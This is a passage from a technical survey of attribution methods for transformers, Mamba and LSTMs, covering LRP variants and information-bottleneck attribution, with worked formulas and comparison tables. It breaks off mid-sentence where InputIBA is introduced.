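$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

In the example, the two tokens get 1.6 and −0.2. Layer normalisation also becomes linear, because the scale factor cancels out of the rule and leaves only the subtraction of the mean. In PyTorch, calling `detach()` on the attention weights and the standard deviation stops the gradient there, so ordinary gradient × input applies these rules without separate code. This takes no longer than gradient × input without the `detach()` calls, and usually takes less time, because there are fewer derivatives to compute.

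### Most of the gain comes from normalisation

Ali and colleagues tested the maps by starting with a text made entirely of placeholder tokens and restoring the real ones, most relevant first. The table shows the area under the curve of the correct class's probability as tokens are restored, so higher is better. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, and the third task is recognising emotions in tweets.

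| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.542 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.554 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Normalisation held constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 |
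| Both held constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 |

Fixing the normalisation accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Fixing attention alone made the IMDB result slightly worse, and on SST-2 it added only 0.001 once the normalisation was fixed. The attention fix helped more in a second test, which removed the least relevant tokens first and measured the squared change in the model's scores. In this test, the error on SST-2 fell from 2.10 with gradient × input to 1.78 with the normalisation fixed and 1.56 with both fixed.

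The attributions also added up to nearly the output score on a film-review model and a graph transformer that classified handwritten digits. Ali and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to bias terms. With gradient × input, the totals for the digit model were almost anticorrelated with its output.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks, in particular their activation functions. The usual remedy is to pass relevance through an activation function unchanged, as with tanh in an LSTM.

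### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights, which the model already computes, can serve as a saliency map. Jain and Wallace argued against this use in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), because the weights often disagreed with gradient-based scores and very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation.

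A weight shows how much of one vector the head mixes into another, but not whether that vector raised or lowered the output, or what later layers did with the result. In the example above, the second token has a weight of 0.2 and a contribution of −0.2, so a map of the weights would show it as mild support. Attention rollout partly addresses the problem by combining the weights across layers, but it still performs far worse than gradient × input on all three datasets in the table. Raw weights are therefore useful for seeing where a head reads from, but poor for ranking the tokens behind a prediction.

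### Sending relevance through the softmax

Holding the attention weights constant has the same drawback as the signal rule in LSTMs. The query gets no relevance, and the tokens get none for attracting attention. If a question word's only role is to direct attention to a name, the name gets all the relevance from that head.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore let relevance continue through the softmax and back to the queries and keys. Where two input-dependent quantities are multiplied, each gets half. For the softmax, with match scores $q_i$ and weights $p_i$, the general formula for gradient × input becomes

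$$R(q_i) = q_i\Big(R(p_i) - p_i \sum_j R(p_j)\Big)$$

A match score gets positive relevance if it is positive and its weight received more than its proportional share, and negative relevance if it is positive and its weight received less. The example shows how the three approaches differ:

| Rule | First token | Second token | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 2.73 |
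| Attention weights held constant | 1.60 | −0.20 | 0 | 1.40 |
| AttnLRP's rules | 0.91 | −0.04 | 0.17 | 1.03 |

The output is 1.4, so AttnLRP's rules lose 0.37 here. They lose it in the softmax, which would give each token a weight of 0.5 even if all match scores were zero. That part of the weights doesn't depend on any match score, much as a bias doesn't depend on any input.

*AttnLRP* reports that its method takes about as much computation as one backward pass and also scores units inside the network. The documentation for the accompanying software, LXT, describes the computation as constant and the memory as growing with the square root of the number of layers. "Constant" can only refer to the number of passes, since each pass still visits every layer. The documentation also claims that AttnLRP outperforms gradient, decomposition and perturbation methods, but DeltaTrace usually did better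 than AttnLRP in the comparison by Liang and colleagues.

Other groups have made the approach easier to apply. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) runs it on forecasting models as gradient × input with modified derivatives, then averages the absolute scores over many samples to find which past variables matter. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to operations in the graph that automatic differentiation software already builds, so users don't have to rewrite each model.

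Holding the attention weights constant shows which tokens supplied the content, while AttnLRP also counts their effect on the attention weights. The choice between the two methods depends on which of these the user wants to know. When the answer matters, removing the highest-scoring tokens one at a time is a useful further check, because LRP and this kind of test can disagree on transformers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this disagreement.

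### A recurrence that adds up, until its coefficients move

Several other transformer techniques carry over to newer recurrent models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) steered the output of Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model, by adding vectors to their activations. They also read provisional next-token predictions from the models' middle layers, and trained probes that found the right answers inside a Mamba model fine-tuned to give wrong ones. Most of these methods worked, though steering often had a smaller effect than in transformers of similar size.

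None of these techniques scores the parts of an input. For that, a plain linear recurrence is the easiest case there is. Take

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t$$

with inputs 2, 0 and 1. The state goes from 1 to 0.9 to 1.31. The first input contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.81 to the final state, the second contributes nothing, and the last contributes 0.5. Gradient × input, LRP and occlusion with zeros all give these numbers.

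In Mamba, this sum fails in three places. First, the coefficients depend on the input. Suppose the model computes the retention factor at the last step as $1 - 0.1x_3$. With $x_3 = 1$, the factor is still 0.9 and the final state is still 1.31. But a larger $x_3$ now also reduces how much of the previous state is retained, so the derivative of the final state with respect to $x_3$ is 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.41. Gradient × input gives 0.81 and 0.41, which add up to 1.22 instead of 1.31.

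Second, Mamba uses the SiLU activation, $x\,\sigma(x)$, which is a product of two terms that both depend on $x$. An input of 2 produces 1.76, but gradient × input assigns it a relevance of 2.18. Third, each block multiplies the output of the recurrence by a gate computed from the same input. If that output is 1.31 and the gate is 0.8, the product is 1.05, and gradient × input sends 1.05 down both branches, so the relevance doubles, and it doubles again in the next block.

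### Three repairs and what each is worth

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) repairs all three. It holds the coefficients of the recurrence constant, which restores 0.81 and 0.5 in the example. It also holds $\sigma(x)$ constant in the SiLU and gives each branch at the gate half of the relevance. As with transformers, the user makes these changes with `detach()` and then runs gradient × input.

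To measure faithfulness, they removed the parts of each input in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and subtracted the area under the second score curve from the area under the first. Random maps score about zero. The table shows the results when one repair is missing, for the 130-million-parameter Mamba on SST-2 and for Vim-S, a vision model based on Mamba, on ImageNet.

| Version | SST-2 | ImageNet |
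|---|---|---|
| Without the recurrence repair | 0.577 | 0.144 |
| Without the gate repair | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |

The input-dependent recurrence does by far the most damage. The SiLU repair hardly matters in comparison.

More surprisingly, when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues held the gate constant, which is equivalent to the signal rule, they scored only 1.577 on SST-2 and 3.592 on ImageNet. This was worse than leaving the relevance doubled, even though holding the gate constant conserves the total. For LSTMs, the equal split failed instead. One likely reason is that a SiLU gate, unlike a sigmoid gate, can reach zero or go negative. The argument that singles out the signal because the gate never reaches zero therefore no longer holds, and the gate branch may carry content of its own. A rule that works for one kind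 of gate needs to be tested again on another.

With all three repairs, MambaLRP had the best score on every model and dataset. These are the results for the 2.8-billion-parameter language model on three text tasks and for Vim-S on images. The biographies are short texts about medical staff, and the model has to identify each person's occupation.

| Method | SST-2 | Biographies | Emotions in tweets | ImageNet (Vim-S) |
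|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −1.533 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 4.314 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout for Mamba | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.530 | 2.427 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.341 | 5.326 | 3.849 | 2.676 |
| LRP with only the normalisation fixed | 0.820 | 5.305 | 5.094 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 5.637 | 4.715 |

Negative scores mean that removing the parts a method rated important did less harm than removing the others. Gradient × input scores below zero in all four columns, though only slightly on SST-2 and ImageNet. The attention methods here rewrite Mamba's recurrence as attention weights, and they beat gradient × input in every column. This is the reverse of what Ali and colleagues found for raw attention in transformers, mostly because gradient × input does so badly on Mamba.

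MambaLRP's attributions also add up to nearly the output score, and the remaining gap comes from biases. On the smallest model, it took 0.43 seconds per biography, compared with 0.76 for gradient × input and 22.8 for integrated gradients with 30 steps. With optimised code for the recurrence, the times fell to 0.031, 0.034 and 0.97 seconds. MambaLRP has to store the activations and gradients, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

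Relevance maps can reveal that a model took the right answer from the wrong part of the text. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey, 6300, in a long filler text that also contained the instruction "Pass the key to room 6300". The model gave the correct number, but the map assigned the relevance to the room number instead of the passkey sentence. An accuracy test alone would have missed this. One could check the map directly by changing the room number and running the model again.

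They also used the maps to examine how far back in a text Mamba uses information. On texts of up to 8,192 tokens, the smallest Mamba model relied mainly on the last few tokens, but some relevant tokens were much further back. For example, when it completed an album's release date with "1972", the map highlighted earlier dates in the text. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a transformer, relied more on tokens at intermediate distances, though the difference in size makes this a poor comparison of the two architectures.

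### Crediting the coefficients

By holding the coefficients constant, MambaLRP gives an input no credit for making the model remember or forget. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, divide this credit too. They run the network on the input and on a baseline, as DeltaTrace does, and explain the difference between the two class scores. If a product $ab$ changes from $a^0 b^0$ to $ab$, with $\Delta a = a - a^0$ and $\Delta b = b - b^0$, the shares are

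$$R_a = b^0\,\Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0\,\Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

In the example, take a baseline of all zeros. The retention factor at the last step falls from 1 to 0.9, and the state it multiplies rises from 0 to 0.9. The factor gets half of −0.1 × 0.9, or −0.045, and the state gets 0.855. The −0.045 belongs to the last input, which caused the extra forgetting:

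| Method | First input | Last input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.81 | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| MambaLRP | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.31 |
| MambaLIFT | 0.855 | 0.455 | 1.31 |

Mamba also multiplies three changing quantities when it writes an input into the state: the input, a coefficient and a step size. MambaLIFT credits each factor with its own effect, half of each effect it shares with one other factor, and a third of the effect all three share.

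Kakati and Puhan tested the method only on images, with two sizes of VMamba, a vision model that scans each picture in four directions. These versions have no output gate, so the results don't test how the method handles the third of Mamba's problems. MambaLIFT's totals matched their target to about one part in ten million, while MambaLRP's typically missed theirs by 31% on the smaller model and 19% on the larger. Kakati and Puhan point out that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. MambaLIFT explains a difference between two runs, so biases cancel, and VMamba has more biases than the model on which MambaLRP was first tested.

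On 1,000 held-out images, with removed pixels replaced by the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 for faithfulness and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller model. On the larger model they scored 3.81 and 3.72. With blurred pixels instead, the two methods were about equal. MambaLIFT took 3.2 to 8.7 seconds per image on the smaller model, depending on whether it processed its four baselines together, and MambaLRP took 0.06 seconds. Part of that gap comes from MambaLIFT's higher numerical precision, but its small gain in faithfulness still takes a lot of extra computing time.

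Much of the score for both MambaLIFT and MambaLRP comes from a rule that gives extra weight, in convolutional layers, to contributions with the same sign as the output. Without this rule, on the images used for tuning, MambaLIFT fell from 4.10 to 2.79 and MambaLRP from 3.85 to 1.89. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the rule in their language models, so the ranking on images may not hold for text.

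The choice of baseline matters at least as much as it does for integrated gradients. The map from an average-colour baseline had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the map from a black baseline and 0.22 with the map from a white one, although all three maps satisfied conservation. Checking conservation can also miss programming errors. When Kakati and Puhan deliberately put a wrong SiLU derivative into their code, the totals remained correct, and only a comparison with ordinary gradients for very small changes revealed the error.

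MambaLIFT can also measure how much relevance passes through the model's memory, but this share is a poor guide to what the memory does. With noise images as baselines, MambaLIFT attributed 30% of the difference in class score to memory. But when Kakati and Puhan stopped the recurrence from carrying differences from the baseline forward, the class score rose by 29% of that difference instead of falling. A better way to test whether a model needs its memory for a prediction is therefore to cut the memory and measure the output.

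## Placing an information bottleneck inside a language model

Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA) adds noise to a hidden layer instead of passing a score backwards. It therefore needs no special rules for gates, softmax or normalisation, and works on a transformer almost unchanged. But it scores hidden positions, and in a language model the vector at each position contains information about more than the word at that position.

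### The cost of one feature

Let $R$ be one feature of the hidden layer, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over a sample of ordinary inputs. The bottleneck replaces it with

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

where $\lambda$ is the feature's value in the bottleneck mask. At $\lambda = 1$ the feature passes untouched. At $\lambda = 0$ the later layers receive noise with the feature's usual mean and spread, which contains nothing about this input. In between, Schulz and colleagues note, the match with the usual values is imperfect. With a fixed mask of 0.5, for example, $Z$ has only half the variance of $R$.

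An optimiser adjusts all the mask values together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the classification loss, which grows as the target class becomes less probable, $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the amount of information that passes through the bottleneck, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that information.

Ideally, $\mathcal{L}_I$ would be the mutual information between $R$ and $Z$, which is how much $Z$ reveals about $R$ on average. Computing that requires the distribution of $Z$ over all inputs, and there is no formula for it in a trained network. Schulz and colleagues use a Gaussian with the feature's own mean and variance in its place. The cost of a feature is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, between $Z$ for this input and that Gaussian. With $r =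 (R-\mu)/\sigma$, the feature's distance from its mean in standard deviations, it comes to

$$\text{cost in bits} = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1}{2}\right]$$

For a feature two standard deviations from its mean and a mask value of 0.5, the first term is 0.693 and the second is (0.25 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0.125, so the total is 0.818 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 1.18 bits. For a feature exactly at its mean, the second term is (0.25 − 1)/2 = −0.375, and the total is still 0.46 bits. It is above zero because $Z$ now varies only half as much as it normally would, and learning that a feature is close to average is also information. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the total grows without limit, because a number without noise could carry any amount of information.

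These costs are too high on average. The exact relation is

$$\mathcal{L}_I = I[R,Z] + D_{KL}\big[P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big]$$

where $P(Z)$ is the true distribution, $Q(Z)$ is the Gaussian that stands in for it, and the last term can't be negative. For a feature that really is Gaussian and has a fixed mask of 0.5, the average cost is 0.64 bits and the true mutual information is 0.50.

Treating the features as independent can cause a larger error. If two features are exact copies and each gets its own noise, the method counts 1.28 bits, although together they carry only 0.79. A transformer has hundreds of features per token, many of them correlated, so a token's total in bits is an upper limit that may be well above the true amount.

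### What a score of zero guarantees

A feature is assigned zero bits only if its mask value is zero, which means the network received pure noise in its place. If the network still predicted the target class, the feature wasn't needed for that prediction. The bit estimate never understates how much information passes through.

The guarantee applies only to the network with noise added, not to its normal operation. A region that scores zero may still contain evidence. If a photograph shows two dogs, for example, the optimiser can keep one and discard the other. The maps also vary slightly between runs because the noise is random.

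The bottleneck must also preserve the model's prediction, and whether it does depends on $\beta$. Schulz and colleagues measured this on ResNet-50, an image network with 76.0% accuracy. They express $\beta$ relative to $k$, the number of values in the hidden layer.

| Setting of β | Average cost per value in the layer | Accuracy with the fitted masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% |
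| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% |

The average cost was 2.5 before optimisation. At 100/k, the network no longer predicted the correct class in more than half of the cases, so a zero at that setting does not guarantee anything.

The first two rows show the opposite problem. The network was far more accurate after losing most of its information, because the optimiser is given the target class and removes the evidence against it. A fitted mask can therefore produce a label that the network would not have chosen without the mask. One check is to fit a second mask for a wrong label. If the second mask requires about as few bits as the first, the map mainly shows that the optimiser can find support for any label it is given.

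### From photographs to BERT

For images, Schulz and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose a middle layer and estimate the mean and variance of each feature over many images.
2. Write each mask value as $\lambda = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha)$ and start with $\alpha = 5$, which gives $\lambda \approx 0.993$, so almost everything passes.
3. Make ten copies of the image's hidden layer, each with different noise, and take ten steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 1.
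4. Blur the mask slightly at every step.
5. Add up the cost over all features at each grid position, and enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image.

IBA's developers chose $\beta$ and the other settings by how well the maps did in a deletion test, so part of IBA's lead on that test comes from tuning. The lead was larger on a test they hadn't tuned for, which measures the share of the highest-scored pixels that fall inside a box drawn around the object. On ResNet-50 that share was 0.620 for IBA and 0.468 for the next best method.

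The blurring and enlarging steps have no counterpart in text. Blurring removes a grid pattern that appears because some convolutional layers skip positions. BERT, a transformer that processes a whole text at once, skips none. Blurring would also make the mask values of neighbouring words more alike, but words such as "not" and "good" may need very different values. Enlarging is unnecessary because every layer already has one vector per token.

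The rest of the method is the same as for image networks. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on several classification tasks and added the noise after the ninth of its 12 layers, in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*. They kept the starting value, the ten steps, the ten copies and the learning rate. A token's score is the sum of the KL divergences of all features in its vector.

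They set $\beta$ to $10^{-5}$ on most tasks, following a rule of thumb that makes the weighted information term about ten times the classification loss. When $\beta$ was $10^{-6}$ or lower, the map was no longer useful, doing only about as well in the deletion test as a map made directly from the hidden vectors without a bottleneck.

When $\beta$ is close to zero, every mask value stays near 0.993, and the information formula gives each feature a constant plus a term proportional to $r^2$. The token scores then only rank the vectors by their distance from the average, whatever the model predicts. A user can compute that distance separately, and if it ranks the tokens in the same order as the map, $\beta$ is too small.

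To choose the layer, Jiang and colleagues ran the deletion test on 1,000 IMDB film reviews with the bottleneck after each layer in turn. Earlier layers generally gave better maps, but layers 8 and 9 gave the best, followed by layer 1. They suggest that layer 1 works because the tokens are still distinct there, and that layers 8 and 9 work because they hold most of what the model needs. In support, they cite work on stopping BERT before its last layer, which found that its answers after layer 8 or 9 are not much worse than its final ones.

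### The results on text classification

The main comparison measured how far the probability of the target class fell in the original model, without the bottleneck, when the 11% of tokens with the highest scores were removed. LIME, one of the other methods, deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. The task in MNLI and RTE is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and MNLI has separate test sets for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. The task in AG News is to identify the topic of a news item.

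| Dataset | IBA | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| MNLI, familiar texts | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| MNLI, unfamiliar texts | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| AG News | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| RTE | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Jiang and colleagues claim that IBA outperforms both other methods on all four datasets, but at this point in the test it does so on three. On AG News, IBA lowered the probability by 0.029, less than integrated gradients (0.036) or LIME (0.033). None of the methods changed the probability much there, perhaps because many words in a news item indicate the same topic. IBA's lead on RTE is small, and that test set has only 277 examples.

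IBA's large leads on IMDB and MNLI are harder to dismiss, but the competing methods were run with weak settings. Jiang and colleagues gave integrated gradients 10 steps, although Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed at least 20, and they gave LIME only 100 altered copies per text because the graphics card lacked the memory for more. On that card, 25,000 texts took about 10 hours with IBA, 13 with LIME and 2 with integrated gradients, so integrated gradients could have run several times as many steps in the time IBA took. The choice of layer may also have helped IBA on IMDB, since the layer was chosen using the same kind of test on the same dataset.

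### Positions and words

The main objection to these maps is that by layer 9 a position holds information from many tokens, so its score doesn't measure the importance of the original word alone. Suppose BERT reads "not good" and has combined the two words at the position of "good" by that layer. The mask that passes the least information while preserving the label "negative" keeps that position and replaces the position of "not" with noise. The map then highlights "good" as the reason for a negative verdict and gives "not" a score of zero, although deleting "not" would change the model's answer. The guarantee still holds for the vector in layer 9, but not for the word in the text.

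This problem grows with the amount of mixing. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured mixing in BERT with gradients. They computed how strongly each hidden vector responds to each input token and divided by the total over all tokens. The median share of a position's own token had fallen to 30.6% after the first layer and kept falling with depth, but that token was usually still the largest single contributor. Most of the rest came from nearby tokens. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) extends this measure to single attention heads, so that a user can trace the information a head uses back to the input tokens.

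A different measurement makes the mixing look much milder. Each attention block adds its result to the vector that was already there, through what engineers call a residual connection, and then normalises the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the output of the whole block exactly into a part from the position itself and a part from all other positions, and compared the lengths of the two vectors. These are the average shares of the other positions in BERT-base:

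| What the measurement includes | Share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and the length of the vectors they multiply | 85.2% |
| The same, plus the residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, plus normalisation | 18.8% |

One attention block leaves about 81% with the position itself, while Brunner and colleagues found only 30.6% after one layer. Much of the gap could come from how the two studies add up the contributions of other tokens. If each of the other 57 tokens in a 58-token sentence, the average length in Brunner and colleagues' data, contributes 4% as much as the word itself, adding the sizes of their contributions gives 2.28 times the word's own contribution and leaves the word a share of 30%. But if the 57 vectors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about 0.30 times as long as the word's own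 vector, which gives the word a share of 77%. The two studies also cover different operations, since Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the feed-forward network in each layer.

Even 19% per block adds up. If each of nine blocks kept 81% of what it received, only 15% would remain after the ninth. This calculation is a simplification, but the figure for a single block doesn't justify treating each position at layer 9 as a single word.

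Other experiments show that a position's hidden vector retains clear information about its input word. Brunner and colleagues trained a simple mapping from hidden vectors back to input vectors and could usually identify which word of the sentence a vector belonged to, though less reliably in the later layers. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020) found that BERT's output layer could almost reconstruct the input text from most of the hidden layers, which it had never received in training. But identifying a word takes very little information. Picking one token out of 58 needs less than 6 bits, and a vector of hundreds of numbers can hold that along with a great deal of information about the context.

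Jiang and colleagues tested this more directly by deleting actual words from the input. On IMDB and MNLI, the words at the highest-scoring positions mattered far more than random ones. The map therefore ranked words usefully despite the mixing, though any single word's score could still be wrong.

The bottleneck can also go after the first layer, where Jiang and colleagues got nearly their best results on IMDB and where information from different positions has mixed the least. Comparing the resulting map with one from layer 9 takes little extra work. If a word scores high only in the layer 9 map, its position has probably collected information from elsewhere in the text.

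Special positions cause an extreme form of the same problem. BERT's classifier takes its answer from the vector of a marker at the start of the text, and a text generator takes its next token from the last position. By a late layer, that one vector may already contain the whole answer. The cheapest mask would then keep it and replace every word with noise, and the map would be blank apart from the marker. A user should therefore look at the marker's score before leaving it out of the picture. (IBA fails on an LSTM for a related reason.)

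### Bottlenecks without a label

IBA needs a target class, which models that only compare inputs don't have. CLIP, for example, turns an image and a caption into two vectors and measures how similar they are. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) adapts IBA to such models in a method called M2IB. To explain a caption, M2IB adds noise inside the text encoder and searches for the mask that passes the least information while keeping the caption's vector similar to the image's. To explain an image, it adds the noise inside the image encoder and keeps the image's vector similar to the caption's.

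M2IB also simplifies the noise, and this affects what its scores mean. The noise has a mean of zero and one variance $s^2$ for all features, and the method measures cost against a Gaussian with variance 1. A completely masked feature then costs

$$\frac{s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2}{2 \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

which is zero only if $s^2 = 1$. With $s^2 = 0.1$, a feature that passes nothing still costs 1.0 bit, and with 0.01 it costs 2.6 bits. Wang and colleagues tried all three values. The best score in each of their four searches came with a variance of 1, in one case tied with 0.1, so their chosen settings avoid the problem.

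On captions from the web, M2IB did best in a test that replaced the highest-scoring half of the tokens with padding and retrained CLIP. The loss rose by 60.4%, compared with 53.6% for the next best method. Wang and colleagues had chosen M2IB's settings using the same test, but on different examples.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues kept only the half of each caption's words that a method scored highest, and counted how often this half matched the image better than the full caption did. On web captions, the rate was 38.6% for M2IB and 46.9% for KernelSHAP, which tries many combinations of words. On chest X-ray reports, it was 35.5% for M2IB and 57.2% for RISE, which averages the effects of random masks. They explain that captions are short enough for methods like KernelSHAP and RISE to try a large share of the possible combinations. For one image and its caption, RISE took 7.8 seconds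 and M2IB took 1.2.

M2IB's performance depends heavily on its settings. In the search on web captions, the retraining score ranged from 8.5 to 18.2 across 27 combinations of layer, $\beta$ and noise variance. Anyone who uses M2IB on a new model will have to repeat that search.

M2IB also assumes that the caption describes the image. If it doesn't, the optimiser still looks for whatever makes the two vectors similar, much as IBA finds support for a wrong label. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, let the strength of the fit vary from pair to pair. A small extra network predicts a variance $\sigma^2$ for each pair, and the quantity to minimise becomes, in simplified form,

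$$\frac{d}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{\text{misfit}}{\sigma^2} + \beta \times \text{information}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and the misfit measures how far the masked input is from its partner. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives $\sigma^2 = 2 \times \text{misfit}/d$. A pair that fits badly therefore gets a high variance, which weakens the pull of the misfit term and lets the optimiser mask more. For the mask, doubling $\sigma^2$ has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The full version multiplies the first two terms by a power of $\sigma^2$ to steady the optimisation, which takes back part of this effect.

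Huang and colleagues tested TIB on photographs with known objects, using both correct and partly wrong captions. With correct captions, the overlap between the highlighted region and the object was 16.3% for TIB and 14.2% for M2IB. With captions containing deliberate errors, it was 11.8% for TIB and 8.7% for M2IB. When they reversed the learned variances, so that bad pairs got the strongest fit, the results became much worse, which suggests that the variances track how well an image and its caption match.

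The results are less clear for the words of ordinary web captions. The shortened caption matched the image better than the full one in 41.1% of cases with TIB and 37.8% with M2IB, but TIB also had a larger average loss of similarity (1.10 against 0.90). Neither method accounts for the mixing of information between positions. Wang and colleagues placed the M2IB bottleneck in the later layers of a 12-layer text encoder, so the scores again apply to positions rather than to the original words.

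### Bottlenecks on attention's messages

Another option is to put the noise in attention, since only attention moves information between positions. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) does this in a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. The model has 12 layers with three attention heads each, and every head has its own bottleneck. A small encoder turns the head's output for a patch into a noisy code, and a decoder turns the code into an update, which the model adds to the patch's vector. The training loss includes a total penalty for all these codes, multiplied by $\beta$.

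This measures the mixing itself. A patch that has received no messages contains only its own content, and for every other patch the bottleneck penalty sets an upper limit on how much information came from elsewhere. But the penalty is assigned to the receiving patch, so finding the source still requires the head's attention weights.

Murphy trained the models on photographs in 100 classes. The model reached 69.2% accuracy without attention, and the ordinary version reached 78.2%. Sending about 1 nat of messages per ten patches raised accuracy by one to two percentage points, and about 1 nat per patch added roughly two more. Under the highest penalty on information, only one of the 36 heads still sent messages. That number rose to four and then 14 at lower penalties, and to all 36 at a very low one.

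With so few active heads, Murphy could work out what one of them does. The single remaining head seemed to mark patches whose pattern repeats elsewhere in the image. To test this, Murphy pasted copies of a patch into 4, 16 or 64 other places, and the head's message for that patch shifted further as the number of copies grew. The highest-penalty models from three random starts all had a head of this kind.

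IBA and the BERT version add noise to a network that was not trained with it, so the network may behave differently from normal. Murphy trained with the bottlenecks to avoid this problem. However, this produces a new model for each penalty on information, and none of these models explains a network that is already deployed. The bottlenecks also lower accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the penalty is zero.

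The low end of this range would be much less useful for language models. Without attention, a vision transformer can still use every patch to predict the label, and it lost only nine points, but a text generator would have to predict each next token from the current one alone.

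## Information bottlenecks for recurrent networks

In BERT, residual connections carry a token's own vector from layer to layer, which may be why IBA could still rank words after nine layers of mixing. A standard LSTM has no such connections. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) tried IBA on an LSTM in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, and it gave high scores to all the words in a film review.

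### IBA on a four-layer LSTM

Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer LSTM to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative. They added the noise after the last LSTM layer and used the score of each hidden vector as the score of the word at the same position. This is possible because an LSTM layer outputs one vector per word, but each vector summarises the text so far, not just that word.

If every word writes the same amount into an LSTM's memory and the forget gate is 0.95, the memory holds one part from the current word, 0.95 from the word before it, 0.90 from the one before that, and so on. In a long text, this adds up to 20 parts, so the current word supplies 5% of the memory at its position. Each additional layer mixes information from different words again.

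IBA's highlights then depend on how the classifier reads these vectors. If it uses only the final one, IBA attributes the whole prediction to the last word, much as it can with BERT's start marker. If the classifier averages the vectors, many positions may encode the same prediction, and IBA's information penalty favours keeping a little of each. The feature in the earlier example, two standard deviations from its mean, had a penalty of 1.18 bits at a mask value of 0.5. Ten positions with the same feature can supply the same total signal at mask values of 0.05 each, for a combined penalty of only 0.11 bits. The resulting map is evenly highlighted, even if only a few words determined the prediction.

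The settings may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.00005 for this bottleneck, whereas IBA uses 1 on images. With the usual ten steps and starting value, a rate this low would leave every mask value near 0.993 and give every word almost the same score. The reported rate could be a misprint, or they may have run many more steps. Anyone repeating the experiment should check that the mask values have changed from their starting value.

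### From the hidden layer back to the words

The simplest fix is to add the noise to the word embeddings, where each vector belongs to a single word. Zhang and colleagues argue against this because IBA's Gaussian approximation gets less accurate closer to the input. It overestimates the information there, so the penalty becomes too strong and the optimiser also removes useful features. On an image network, a broom that mattered to the prediction disappeared from the map as they moved the bottleneck towards the first layer. But they don't report this test on the LSTM, and Jiang and colleagues got some of their best BERT maps from the first layer.

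InputIBA, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses the hidden layer to guide a mask on the embeddings:

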